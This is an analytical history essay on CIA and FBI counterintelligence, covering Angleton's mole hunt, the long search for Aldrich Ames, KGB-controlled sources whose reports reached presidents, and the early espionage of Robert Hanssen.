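Golitsyn also accused David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, even though Murphy shared Angleton's beliefs. Murphy accepted the Monster Plot, and his division thought at least twelve other Soviet sources were plants. The FBI saw no reason to investigate him in 1965 and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970, but Angleton still distrusted him.

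The search produced one identification that the FBI accepted, which was that Sasha was Igor Orlov. Orlov was apparently a contract agent in Germany rather than a CIA officer, and he had stopped working for the agency in 1961. After Angleton left, a lawyer spent more than a year reading every HONETOL file and, according to the CIA history, found nothing of merit. The Washington Times (2025) has since revived a claim that the CIA officer John Paisley was the real mole. The claim relies partly on what Angleton, who had been wrong about many people, supposedly told Paisley's wife.

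Congress passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family. Karlow received his money in 1989, 26 years after he was forced out. Deseret News reports that every officer who suffered received compensation, though Royden mentions only these two.

In a survey of Angleton's staff around 1959, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, advised that only the Office of Security should investigate employees. This would have separated the people who developed theories about the KGB from the people who judged colleagues. Instead, Angleton's staff did both, and lent personnel files to Golitsyn. The CIA later recovered several boxes of classified papers from Golitsyn's farmhouse in New York.

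### The inquiries into Roger Hollis

The suspicion spread to allied services. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police dismissed Leslie James Bennett, a senior officer in its work against Soviet spies, after consulting Golitsyn about him. Cram (1992) writes in *A Review of Counterintelligence Literature, 1975-1992* that there was no substantial evidence against Bennett and that he had passed his polygraph tests.

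In Britain, the Cambridge spies had made it easy to believe in a senior mole, and investigators looked into Roger Hollis, the head of MI5 from 1956 to 1965. MI5 questioned him after he retired but did not establish that he had spied. In 1974 the government asked Lord Trend, a former Cabinet Secretary, to review the inquiries. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in 1981 that Trend had agreed with those who thought Hollis innocent, while accepting that nobody could prove his innocence. Peter Wright, an MI5 officer who had worked on the case, continued to accuse Hollis in his memoir *Spycatcher*.

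### What the suspicion cost the CIA

Hart found that almost all the CIA's important Soviet and East European sources between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, so Angleton's theory did the most harm where the agency got most of its human intelligence. Veterans told Royden's sources that the theory paralysed operations, and senior officers told Hart that it set the CIA's programmes back "by a number of years". In 1968 the agency's inspector general criticised the Soviet division for being too pessimistic and blamed its preoccupation with Nosenko.

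This evidence does not measure the damage. Hart had no time to examine most of the case files, and he wrote that nobody knew how many more agents and defectors the CIA might have gained. The paralysis was also only partial. Helms resisted Angleton's claim that Oleg Penkovsky, who had supplied vital information during the Cuban missile crisis, was a false source. The CIA also kept running Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, although Angleton insisted that the KGB controlled him. Polyakov became one of the CIA's most productive Soviet sources. The Soviet government executed him after Ames and Hanssen confirmed that he was spying for the Americans.

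The hunt also made real spies harder to catch. Angleton's staff withheld leads from the Soviet division, including some from an FBI source who had supplied large numbers of Soviet military intelligence documents. His successor, George Kalaris, found that the staff had no Russian speakers and that other divisions told it almost nothing. *Counterintelligence in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s* records only one espionage arrest in the United States between 1966 and 1975, and an almost total break between the FBI and CIA from 1966 to 1972. Angleton was not solely to blame for the lack of arrests, since presidents had also told the agencies to look for foreign control of domestic protest.

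### The case for Angleton

Angleton was right that the KGB placed moles in Western services. Besides the Cambridge spies, it had George Blake in MI6 and Heinz Felfe in West German intelligence, whose spying explained some CIA losses in Germany better than a mole at headquarters would. Information from a Polish officer, Michał Goleniewski, exposed both men. Angleton never accepted Goleniewski as genuine, so an agency that consistently followed Angleton's judgement would have ignored that information.

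His defenders also say that vigilance lapsed after William Colby, the CIA's director, forced him out in December 1974. By 1980 the agency had cut his former staff's main card index from 500,000 cards to 28,000. However, many of the cards duplicated other indexes, and Kalaris's team was also clearing out files that held little except newspaper cuttings, including some on members of Congress. Stronger evidence of a lapse is that a reorganisation of the National Security Council in January 1977 left no committee responsible for counterintelligence until a later order corrected this.

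Critics of Angleton commonly say that his hunt made the CIA so ashamed of suspecting its own staff that it reacted slowly when its Soviet agents began to disappear in 1985. Wise made a broader argument in the Los Angeles Times' *How a Hunt for Moles Weakened the CIA's Ability to Unearth Them* (1992), but he wrote it two years before the FBI arrested Ames, so he could not have been explaining that failure.

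The criticism is plausible, because officers who remembered Karlow and Kovich had good reason to want strong evidence before they accused anyone. But even if nobody felt ashamed, later searches could have suffered because Angleton had left behind a counterintelligence staff that knew little about Soviet operations. Officers could also blame a known traitor, the former CIA officer Edward Lee Howard, whom The Intercept (2022) lists with Ames and Hanssen among those who betrayed the agents.

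Slowness alone does not show which of these explanations is right. MI6 defended Philby for years after 1951, though it had no earlier mole hunt to regret. Stronger evidence would be a record from 1985 or soon afterwards of CIA officers declining to investigate colleagues because of what had happened in HONETOL.

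## Aldrich Ames: why the CIA took nine years to find him

Aldrich Ames began selling CIA secrets to Moscow in April 1985, a little over ten years after the agency forced out James Angleton. He was careless. He carried secret cables out of headquarters in plastic bags, often came back from lunch drunk, and paid cash for a house that cost more than seven times his salary. Even so, the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

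Three official inquiries reconstructed the search for Ames. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) is the fullest public account. CIA Inspector General Frederick Hitz examined his own agency the same year, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) covers the FBI.

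### The list of 13 June 1985

In September 1983 Ames became chief of a counterintelligence branch in the CIA's Soviet and East European Division. He judged whether each of the agency's Soviet agents was genuine and whether the KGB had discovered them. The job gave him access to CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

Little in Ames's recent record recommended him for the post. In Mexico City he had recruited few agents and drunk so heavily that a supervisor asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. His new managers did not know this. The man who chose him had worked with him in New York, where Ames had done well. Colin Thompson, the other candidate, recalls in *Aldrich Ames and Me* that this man said he knew Ames but did not know Thompson.

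Ames also had permission to meet Soviet diplomats, because he was helping another CIA office look for possible recruits at their Washington embassy. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the embassy and left the senior KGB officer an envelope containing descriptions of two or three Soviet volunteers who, the CIA believed, were really working for the KGB. He enclosed a page from his division's directory with his name highlighted, and asked for $50,000. He was in debt after separating from his wife, and he reasoned that he was selling the KGB only what it already knew. The KGB paid him on 17 May.

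On 13 June Ames gave a Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin, five to seven pounds of CIA message traffic that identified more than ten of the best Soviet sources of the CIA and FBI. Nobody had asked him for it or promised him more money. He later said he did this because these sources were the people most likely to learn about him and tell the CIA. Konstantin Volkov had nearly exposed Philby in this way. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the agents Ames betrayed.

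### What the CIA thought had happened

The CIA learned of the arrests one at a time, starting in the summer of 1985. Its officers considered several explanations that did not require a spy at headquarters, and the first was partly true.

Edward Lee Howard had joined the CIA in 1981 and trained for a post in Moscow, so he knew about several agents there. The CIA dismissed him in 1983 after a bad polygraph test, and he began talking to the KGB in early 1985. That August a KGB colonel, Vitaly Yurchenko, defected and gave information that identified him. Howard escaped abroad in September. (Ames was one of the three CIA officers who debriefed Yurchenko, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko said.)

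By the end of 1985 the Soviet division knew that Howard could not have betrayed all the arrested agents, because he had never known about some of them. But the CIA did not put figures on this until July 1988, when it had counted 16 recruited agents lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard certainly knew about three and might have known about seven more, which left six that he could not have betrayed. Other totals are higher because they include weaker cases. A November 1986 memorandum, for example, listed 45 Soviet and East European cases that the KGB had broken up or that showed signs of trouble.

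Another possibility was that the KGB was reading CIA messages. In late 1985 the CIA ran tests to provoke a reaction from the KGB, and saw none. This was weak evidence against a leak, since a service reading its enemy's messages would try hard not to react. The theory of a technical leak changed form several times and lasted until at least autumn 1989.

CIA director William Casey asked a senior officer to review the failed cases. In a review of nine or ten pages, the officer attributed each loss to problems in the case itself, such as mistakes by the agent or his handlers. CIA officers said that each case contained the "seeds of its own destruction", and they never entirely gave up this theory. However, spying in Moscow for years is likely to involve some mistakes, so a reviewer who reads only the files of arrested agents will find a possible cause in each one. He also needs to know how many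 agents made similar mistakes and stayed free. The CIA's investigators never made that comparison thoroughly.

In December 1986, a Marine guard named Clayton Lonetree confessed to having had a relationship with the KGB while serving at the American embassy in Moscow. Another Marine said that Lonetree had let the KGB into the building, where the CIA kept records of its operations. The investigators spent months checking this claim. The second Marine withdrew his statement, and Lonetree denied it and passed polygraph tests on the point. By the end of August 1987, most of the team thought the case was a "dry hole". In September, Ames, who was then working in Rome, wrote to the KGB that Lonetree would draw attention away from him, which the case had already done for eight months.

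Two other things led the CIA to underestimate the likelihood of a mole. First, the KGB had arrested the agents in quick succession, and the CIA's specialists believed it would not have done so if a mole had named them, because the arrests would put him in danger. According to Ames, his handlers regretted the risk but thought their political leaders had felt they had little choice. Second, by the spring of 1986 the CIA's new Soviet agents seemed to be surviving, and some officers later took this to mean that the trouble had passed. But in January the division had sharply cut the number of people who knew about new agents, so those agents would also have survived if a mole had lost his access.

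### The KGB's false trails

From October 1985 the KGB tried to persuade the CIA and FBI that their agents were safe or that their loss had an ordinary explanation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes several methods. The KGB spread word among its own staff that Howard was mainly to blame. It gave false explanations to people Ames had betrayed but who had not yet been arrested, and they passed these on to the CIA. It also had one agent already under arrest contact someone in the United States as though nothing had happened.

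The KGB also sent at least one controlled source. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes Aleksandr Zhomov, who offered his services to the CIA's Moscow station in May 1987 as part of the KGB's campaign to protect Ames. The CIA accepted him as a source and gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA information about five of the agents Ames had betrayed. The committee does not name this officer, though the description would fit Zhomov. His information suggested that mistakes by the agents or by CIA officers had caused every loss, a theory that CIA officers already held. They disagreed about whether he was telling the truth, and spent much of the next two years analysing what he had said.

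Some of the CIA's counterintelligence staff recognised by late 1986 that these tricks might form a pattern. They could have inferred that the KGB probably still had a source to protect, since it would hardly have gone to so much trouble otherwise. The source might have been a hidden microphone rather than a person, but careless mistakes could not explain the tricks, and Howard was an unlikely explanation because the CIA had already identified him. Angleton had spent years looking for a mole protected by false sources. The CIA now had such a mole, but the committee found no sign that recognising the tricks brought Angleton's successors any closer to suspecting one.

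### Four people, then one

In October 1986 the CIA set up a Special Task Force of four people, two of them back from retirement. The managers who ordered this wanted people experienced in running agents or in counterintelligence, and did not ask for anyone trained in criminal investigation or finance. They also thought a small team was less likely to alert a mole. The team asked which offices had known about each lost agent, but drew up no formal list of suspects.

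After losing two important Soviet sources of its own, the FBI formed a six-person team called ANLACE. The team found that as many as 250 FBI staff in the Washington field office alone knew about the two sources. It did not try to check any of them for money troubles, drinking or secret contacts, and concentrated instead on possible leaks outside the FBI. In September 1987 it reported that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General points out that the team did not disclose in its report that it had hardly investigated the staff, or that the CIA had been losing agents at the same time.

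By 1988 the FBI's counterintelligence specialists were convinced that a person had caused the losses. But the FBI had disbanded its team, and the CIA's team was busy helping set up a new Counterintelligence Center. The CIA had one investigator on the problem, and he also had other work.

One of his cases concerned an officer in the Soviet division who was spending far more than he earned. After a year the investigator found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed the officer from sensitive work. The false alarm may have made a rich wife seem a more believable explanation when the next officer offered it. The investigator was also looking for a possible KGB agent in a different CIA office, where he reviewed 90 employees and had ten suspects by October 1988. He complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

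### What colleagues had noticed

The CIA had given Ames an innocent reason to meet Chuvakhin. He was supposed to assess the diplomat as a possible recruit and report on each meeting, but he stopped filing reports by July 1985. The FBI, which was watching Soviet diplomats, later identified more than 14 meetings up to July 1986. It asked the CIA for the missing reports two or three times. The CIA answered that there had been three brief contacts and that Ames would send details from Rome, which he never did.

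Ames told the CIA Inspector General that if he had reported his meetings fully, officials might have noticed contradictions, and would probably have seen that the meetings were achieving nothing and stopped them. In Rome, a subordinate suspected that he was leaving meetings with another Soviet official out of his reports. She searched the office database and confirmed it, but did not tell any senior manager.

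His drinking was even easier to see. One Rome supervisor remembered him being drunk about three times a week. After an embassy reception in 1987, he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital, and his boss gave him only a spoken warning. Heavy drinking was common in his part of the CIA, and Hitz concluded that alcohol abuse alone cannot identify a spy. Ames's drinking was still a good reason to keep him away from secrets.

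Ames took a routine polygraph test in May 1986, a year after his first payment. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. Ames said that he worked against the Soviets and worried that they might approach him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. When FBI specialists looked at the charts in 1993, they thought nobody had ever resolved that reaction. They also saw signs of deception in his answers about leaking classified material.

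### The house without a mortgage

In November 1989, soon after Ames returned to Washington, a colleague told the Counterintelligence Center that he seemed to be living beyond his means and had bought an expensive house in Arlington. She had known him when he was short of money, and she knew that his wife Rosario's family was not rich and that he had had access to the lost cases.

The investigator discovered that Ames's house had cost $540,000 and found no record of a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury Department told him about three large cash transactions by Ames, including deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986. That month the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work.

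When he returned in March, his superiors sent him abroad to interview a source about the possible spy in the other office. In June they sent him to Europe to check newly opened East German files for information about CIA operations. In August a defector's story led to another search, which took more than a year and found nothing. In September he ran a routine credit check on Ames, which showed nothing unusual. By December he was worried enough to write to the Office of Security, which handles background checks and polygraphs, and ask for both. But he also suggested innocent sources for the money, such as Rosario's family or insurance on Ames's mother.

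The security officer who ran the background check on Ames did it well and interviewed many of his colleagues. They told her about his spending, his unlocked safe and his frequent contacts with Soviet officials in Rome. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. But the officer who assessed her findings decided they had no counterintelligence implications.

The findings arrived on 12 April 1991, the same day Ames took his first polygraph test since 1986. The examiner did not see them and knew only in general terms that there was a question about money. He asked whether Ames was concealing financial difficulties, and Ames could truthfully say no, because money from the KGB had solved them. When the examiner asked about hidden contacts with foreigners, Ames showed signs of deception for several hours. The examiner wrote in his notes, "I don't think he is a spy, but I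 am not 100% convinced". Four days later, a different examiner asked Ames the same question, and he passed.

The polygraph examiners did not have the facts they needed to ask Ames about his house. He had prepared a notarised letter to show that it was a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked him to explain the purchase. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very little information, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially secure. That autumn the investigators put the inquiry into Ames on hold.

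### Matching deposits to meetings

The wider search had already resumed in April 1991, when two CIA officers who had worked on the losses since the beginning told the FBI that they wanted to try again. The FBI lent them two of its staff, and for the first time investigators from both agencies worked together to identify individual suspects. They found 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and picked out 29, including Ames, for special attention.

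Investigators interviewed Ames in November about how his old office had handled its paperwork. He mentioned twice that he had once left a safe open with case histories inside. He was probably trying to suggest another way the secrets could have got out, but he made the investigators more suspicious.

One CIA officer on the team compiled a detailed chronology of Ames's movements. In the spring of 1992 her superiors ordered the financial inquiry completed, and the investigator wrote to Ames's banks and credit card companies that June. The FBI team members had found nothing about the Chuvakhin meetings in headquarters files, but the records were in the Washington field office. In August the CIA officer compared the dates of the meetings with the bank statements. Ames had usually made his large cash deposits on the business day after he met Chuvakhin.

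The timing of the deposits was much stronger evidence than wealth alone, because family money could explain why Ames was rich but not why he became richer after each meeting with a Soviet diplomat. Suppose a man deposits cash on one working day in twenty, for reasons unrelated to his lunches. The chance that he would do so on the day after each of five particular lunches is (1/20)^5, or one in 3.2 million.

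Nobody on the joint team then asked the FBI to open a case. Both sides waited for the team's final report, which it finished in March 1993, about a year late. By then, the FBI squad waiting to investigate the team's suspects had mostly disbanded. A new squad started work that spring, and in September its members found a torn note in Ames's rubbish about a secret meeting in Bogotá. They hoped to catch him with his handler, but he was due to travel to Moscow for the CIA in late February 1994, so they arrested him on 21 February.

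The team was fairly sure of Ames by October 1992, seven and a half years after he first walked into the embassy, so detection took a little less than nine years. In the last few of those years he worked in the Counterintelligence Center, where he could see data on double-agent operations, and then on narcotics, where he copied secret cables onto floppy disks.

The FBI calculated that Ames spent at least $1,397,300 between April 1985 and November 1993, a period in which his take-home pay was $336,164. He pleaded guilty in April 1994 and received a life sentence. *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he told the court spy wars were "a sideshow". He died in prison on 5 January 2026, aged 84 (CNN, 2026).

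### Attitude, staff or deception

Hitz concluded that finding Ames took so long "not because he was careful and crafty, but because the Agency effort was inadequate". He thought that the failure to finish the financial inquiry promptly had alone delayed the CIA by at least two years. If so, the CIA might have matched the deposits by August 1990 instead of August 1992. That still leaves more than five years, and for most of that time the CIA was not looking at Ames's finances.

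The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General offers a better test of what investigators could have done. The bank records and the reports of Ames's meetings both existed by 1987 or 1988. Only about forty CIA employees had access to all the lost cases. Investigators could have listed them then and checked them for sudden wealth and unreported Soviet contacts without a large staff. The checks would have produced some false alarms, as the officer with the inheritance shows, but would probably have made Ames a leading suspect.

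The CIA had too few investigators largely because of its managers' choices. They kept the team small for secrecy, let other tasks interrupt its work, and were reluctant to bring in outsiders who did not know the clandestine service. Some managers in the Soviet division later said they had kept their distance from the investigation because they were suspects themselves. Hitz thought this a poor excuse, since they could have given the job to a senior officer who was not a suspect.

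Direct evidence from the time shows that attitude mattered. In 1986 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that reviewed the Howard case, criticised the Soviet division for being unable "to think the unthinkable", that one of its own officers could be a spy. Casey wrote to the head of the clandestine service that June that he was appalled. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found little sign that his letter affected the search for the cause of the 1985 losses.

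The 1986 criticisms support part of the common claim that Angleton's mole hunt had made the CIA slow to suspect its staff. They show that the CIA was reluctant to do so, but not that Angleton caused the reluctance. Hitz thought that counterintelligence at the CIA had never recovered its legitimacy after Angleton, but he added that people had come to use the "Angleton Syndrome" as an excuse for playing it down.

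The KGB's deception probably mattered least of the three. It wasted a good deal of the investigators' time and kept them considering the theory of poor tradecraft, though nobody has measured how many months it added. But much of what distracted them came from other sources. Lonetree's confession, by chance, helped Ames, and in late 1991 the joint team lost time investigating a story about a Soviet mole, which a CIA officer had probably made up to advance his career.

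The deception also worked only while the CIA was asking how it had lost each agent. The KGB could supply a false explanation for every case. It could do much less to mislead investigators once they asked who had known about all the lost agents and what those people had in the bank, because the answers were in American records.

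## Reports from Soviet-controlled agents that the CIA passed to presidents

Besides protecting Ames, the KGB's controlled sources gave the CIA reports on Soviet weapons and military plans. Between 1986 and 1994 the CIA sent some of these reports to the Pentagon and the White House without warning readers that the KGB might have decided their contents, although some of the officers responsible knew or suspected that it had.

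John Deutch, who had become the CIA's director that spring, told Congress about this on 31 October 1995. Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, called it the most troubling finding of all. The CIA had not told the readers of its most sensitive human reporting that some of it came from agents "known or suspected of being controlled by the KGB/SVR". (The SVR took over the KGB's foreign spying when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.)

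### How lost agents turned into false reports

Once Ames named the CIA's agents, the KGB could turn some of them into controlled sources. It could also send its own officers to offer to spy for the CIA, as it did with Aleksandr Zhomov.

According to Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, Zhomov offered to tell the CIA which future volunteers were KGB plants if it treated each of them as genuine. Otherwise, he said, the KGB would realise that somebody had talked. This gave the CIA a reason to keep meeting people it had been told were plants, and they soon took up more time than its Moscow station could spare. Zhomov took a payment from the CIA and disappeared in July 1990.

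Ames also helped the KGB make its sources convincing. In a longer statement that December, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames*, Deutch said Ames had told Moscow how the CIA checked whether an agent was genuine, and had handed over finished intelligence, arms control papers and diplomatic cables. During one assignment alone, he supplied a pile of documents 15 to 20 feet high. The KGB could use what it learned about the CIA's checks to prepare a source for them. From the finished intelligence, it could see what American analysts already believed and whether they had accepted earlier feed material. Ames made possible the kind of deception that Angleton had feared in the 1960s.

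Meanwhile, the CIA had lost most of the people who could have contradicted the controlled sources. The controlled sources kept delivering documents, which made this loss easier to miss. Deutch said the United States had found it harder to see how far Russian military technology declined in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Who described the source

CIA rules allowed an officer to send out information from a double agent if the report made clear that the source was controlled or questionable. The Soviet division's reports officers, who wrote the source descriptions, were often the first to see the raw reporting and sometimes knew more about a source than the case officer. The division's chief approved each report before it went to analysts elsewhere in the CIA, who could judge the source only by its description.

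According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports*, intelligence officials put most of the blame on a handful of these officers. Deutch reprimanded Robert Lubbehusen, the division's retired chief reports officer. Officials first said he had sent out reports from double agents without a warning 16 times. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, later raised the count to 27, though he didn't name Lubbehusen. An intelligence source defended Lubbehusen, saying some of the material may have been genuine. His successors also left out warnings, so the practice cannot have been due to one man's bad judgement alone.

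### What the damage assessment counted

On 10 March 1994, less than three weeks after the FBI arrested Ames, Deutch's predecessor, James Woolsey, wrote to Richard Haver, a senior intelligence official, about the damage assessment (*Letter to Richard L. Haver from R. James Woolsey*, 1994). Haver's team of analysts and operations officers spent about a year and a half on the assessment. They sorted the CIA's Soviet agents since the mid-1980s by how likely Moscow was to have found them.

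| Agents | How the team treated their reports | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ames admitted betraying them, and they continued to report | Suspect | Which of the information was true |
| Ames may have betrayed them, or his information may have helped Moscow identify them | Disputed | Whether they were under control at all |
| Neither Ames nor Moscow appeared to have exposed them | Credible | Whether Moscow had found some of them anyway |

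After this sorting, the team still did not know which statements were false, or how much the false ones had mattered. CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a declassified memorandum, describes how the team tried to find out. On 12 January 1995 it asked Pentagon officials to list only the sensitive reports that had had "a major impact" on programmes, policies or doctrine. It planned to study the files on each compromised source, look for signs that his later information "had been adulterated in any way", and then ask the recipients what effect it had had. Somebody at the meeting pointed out that reports were sometimes hard to recognise from their titles.

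This was a reasonable way to find a single report that had changed a major decision, but it was much less likely to find twenty minor reports that had each made a Soviet aircraft look slightly better. It also relied on Pentagon offices to remember what had influenced them and to admit that the KGB might have fooled them.

In December Deutch said the team had identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994. Of these, 95 came from doubtful sources and had gone out without a proper warning. The CIA believed Moscow controlled the sources of 35 of them and had suspicions about the sources of the other 60. Other reports from controlled agents did carry a warning. If the 900 came from the lists that recipients drew up, as the memorandum suggests, 95 is a minimum. Specter and the committee's vice chairman, Bob Kerrey, complained that the CIA had not fully reviewed every report from the double agents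 and that the State Department had taken no part in the survey of recipients.

The two sides also disagreed about how many reports reached presidents. On 9 November Specter said that eleven had reached them without proper disclosure. Most went to Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and at least one went to Bill Clinton shortly before he took office in January 1993. A month after Specter's statement, Deutch said that at least three reports had reached presidents. Two came from sources the CIA had doubts about, and one came from a source it believed Moscow controlled.

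Deutch and Specter may have been counting different things. For example, a report might go to the White House as a document, or an analyst might use a few lines of it in a briefing for the president. Deutch also said "at least", so there may have been more reports than he counted. But by one account all eleven of Specter's reports came from agents the CIA believed were controlled, and Deutch counted only one of those. A few such reports did reach presidents, but the exact number is uncertain.

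### Why officers sent the reports on

Specter said mid-level officers had decided to keep distributing the reports because they thought they had screened out the disinformation. Some reportedly believed that the reporting was genuine and that a warning would distract readers from it.

Feed material is hard to screen because an officer needs an independent way to check a claim before removing it as false, and the most valuable claims from a secret source are usually those that nobody can check. Even true claims can mislead. Suppose a Soviet missile fails seven tests out of ten, and the KGB has its agent hand over the authentic records of the three successes. A reports officer looking for forgeries will find none, and an analyst who reads the three records will think the missile works. The analyst needs to know that the KGB may have chosen which records she sees.

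The Pentagon's demand for information also mattered. One intelligence source recalled "constant demands" from the Pentagon's research and weapons-buying staffs for raw Soviet military intelligence as quickly as possible. Fischer argues that after its losses, the division still needed sources and had to produce reports. The CIA's reward system probably added to this pressure. One reform Deutch announced was to stop treating the number of agents an officer recruited as the main measure of success. Under the old system, an officer who gave up a doubtful source lost a recruit and a supply of reports that customers were asking for.

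Members of Congress suspected that the CIA had left out warnings to protect the doubtful sources. Zhomov's bargain shows how this could happen, since the CIA had to act as though it trusted men it had been told were plants. But the CIA could have met them in Moscow and still put a warning on their reports in Washington, unless it feared that the warning would leak.

*The CIA*, an opinion article by Powers, a historian of the agency, offers a harsher explanation. He thinks the CIA wanted to hide from presidents that it had lost its most important spies in 1985 and early 1986 and did not know why. If the secret reports had suddenly stopped, the White House would have asked what had happened. Hitz, the inspector general, had recommended holding twelve people responsible, including former directors William Webster, Robert Gates and Woolsey. Powers takes this as a sign that the directors had covered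 up the losses.

The three men replied that they had not known about the reports, and that Hitz himself had failed to highlight the problem when he reviewed the Soviet division in 1991. They also said they never saw that review, although a CIA spokesman confirmed that Webster's office had received it. Deutch did not hold the directors responsible. Of the twelve, he reprimanded the only one still at the CIA, gave four others reprimands or warnings, and took no action against five. He said he would have dismissed the other two if they had still worked there.

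Powers concedes that he had no proof of a cover-up that would stand up in court. The agency could also have kept issuing the reports with honest labels, and it did label some. If senior officials had ordered a cover-up, they would probably have wanted all the warnings removed. The known facts fit better with officers who wanted to keep their sources and managers who did not ask enough about them. Even so, people outside the division also had doubts. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director in 1991, said the agency had debated whether some Soviet military documents from 1988 were authentic before it sent them to the Pentagon.

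### Whether the reports changed American decisions

Specter said in the first week that the disinformation had led the United States to spend "billions of dollars" needlessly on weapons. Members of Congress named the F-22 fighter as a possible example. In another case, doubtful sources supplied documents attributing a new capability to a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile, which reportedly prompted costly spending on aircraft radar. By 9 November Specter and Kerrey were more cautious, saying Congress was still trying to establish the disinformation's effect. In December Specter quoted a defence official who put the cost of speeding up certain purchases at about $200 million.

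Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, thought the Soviets had passed only genuine information, to make their double agents credible. He still took Ames's treachery seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA* quotes him as saying that Ames gave Moscow a "veritable library" of secret estimates. Even if Combest was right that every document was genuine, the KGB could have misled the Pentagon by choosing which ones to supply.

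The Pentagon's own review, led by Kenneth Minihan, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, found no policy or weapons purchase that the tainted reports had shaped "in and of itself". James Clapper, a former head of the agency, told the House committee that the reports had affected no such decisions, and Haver agreed. This is good evidence against Specter's first claim. The finding is plausible because a new weapon takes years to approve, and the Pentagon also had satellite photographs and intercepted signals to consider. But for the same reasons, almost no single source could shape a decision by itself, so the finding doesn't rule out that the reports made some decisions a little easier to justify.

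Deutch took a position between the two. He said Moscow had tried to persuade the Americans that it was still a superpower with strong military research. The damage assessment found that the controlled reporting had influenced a late-1980s report on American general purpose forces and studies that changed plans for bases and supplies in a theatre of war. The reporting may also have exaggerated Soviet and Russian work on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times, Deutch said the effect on weapons programmes ranged from "negligible" to "measurable but only on the margin". The assessment team found no major case in which the deception had led arms control negotiators to give up a military capability or accept inspection terms they would otherwise have refused.

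Deutch also told Congress that the controlled reporting "had a substantial role in shaping the debate", according to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996). It could have done so with little effect on purchases, because officials can spend months arguing about exaggerated KGB claims about a Soviet fighter and then buy the aircraft they would have bought anyway. Deutch's account fits the evidence better than the other public accounts, although his estimate of the effect depended partly on what the recipients could remember.

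Powers doubts that Moscow would want to look strong, because the American military build-up was helping to bankrupt the Soviet Union. But a government in decline has an ordinary motive to hide its weakness from an opponent it is negotiating with. Powers suggests that the KGB may instead have been trying to undermine Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to end the arms race. His evidence is mainly that the CIA was slow to see that Gorbachev was a real reformer, which the loss of the agents could explain without any deception. Deutch listed Gorbachev's relations with Communist hardliners among the subjects that the United States had found harder to follow after Ames betrayed its sources.

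### Deceived, or unwilling to pass on a doubt

The CIA made two mistakes with these agents. The first was trusting some who had deceived it completely. In December Deutch spoke of information from agents whom Moscow was controlling "without our knowledge". Nobody in Washington knew that those reports needed a warning. To prevent that mistake, the CIA would have had to test its sources better or catch Ames sooner.

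The KGB had supplied the information in the 95 reports. CIA officers already doubted the sources but did not tell their readers. Kerrey described this failure in the Congressional Record (1995) as the CIA "withholding from its customers" the full details of its sources.

The CIA could reasonably keep using a source it doubted, because some of what he said might be true, and even his false reports could show what Moscow wanted Washington to believe. The agency's rules allowed this as long as it warned readers about its doubts. An analyst who saw the warning could treat the report as evidence of Soviet intentions and look elsewhere for evidence about Soviet missiles.

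Deutch therefore tried to weaken the Soviet division's control over how its sources were presented to others. He created a review process for sensitive reports from human sources under the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts outside the directorate that ran the agents. The directorate also began to involve analysts and counterintelligence officers in checking each source from the start of a case. More people could now question whether an agent was genuine before his reports reached a president, but they were still likely to miss a controlled agent whom nobody doubted.

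## Robert Hanssen: a spy inside the FBI's counterintelligence work

In June 1985, Aldrich Ames sold the KGB the names of agents including Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin, two KGB officers secretly working for the FBI. In October, Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor in New York, gave the KGB both names again in an anonymous letter, in which he asked for $100,000 for a box of American secrets. He had already spied for Soviet military intelligence, and he continued selling secrets to Moscow, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire.

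Most of what the public knows about the case comes from two official reviews. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) is the report of the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, chaired by William Webster, who was the FBI's director when Hanssen began spying. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) is a 31-page public summary of a 674-page secret report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

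### Three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and soon moved to New York. While on a criminal squad, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage, and worked out who some of the FBI's best sources were. In March 1979 he transferred to Soviet counterintelligence. That November he delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, at a trade organisation.

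Hanssen betrayed Dmitri Polyakov, the GRU officer whom Angleton had taken for a false source. According to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, he did so because he feared Polyakov might be a threat to him. Ames gave the same reason for the list he handed over six years later. The GRU paid Hanssen at least $21,000. In the spring of 1981, his wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement, and he broke off contact with the GRU.

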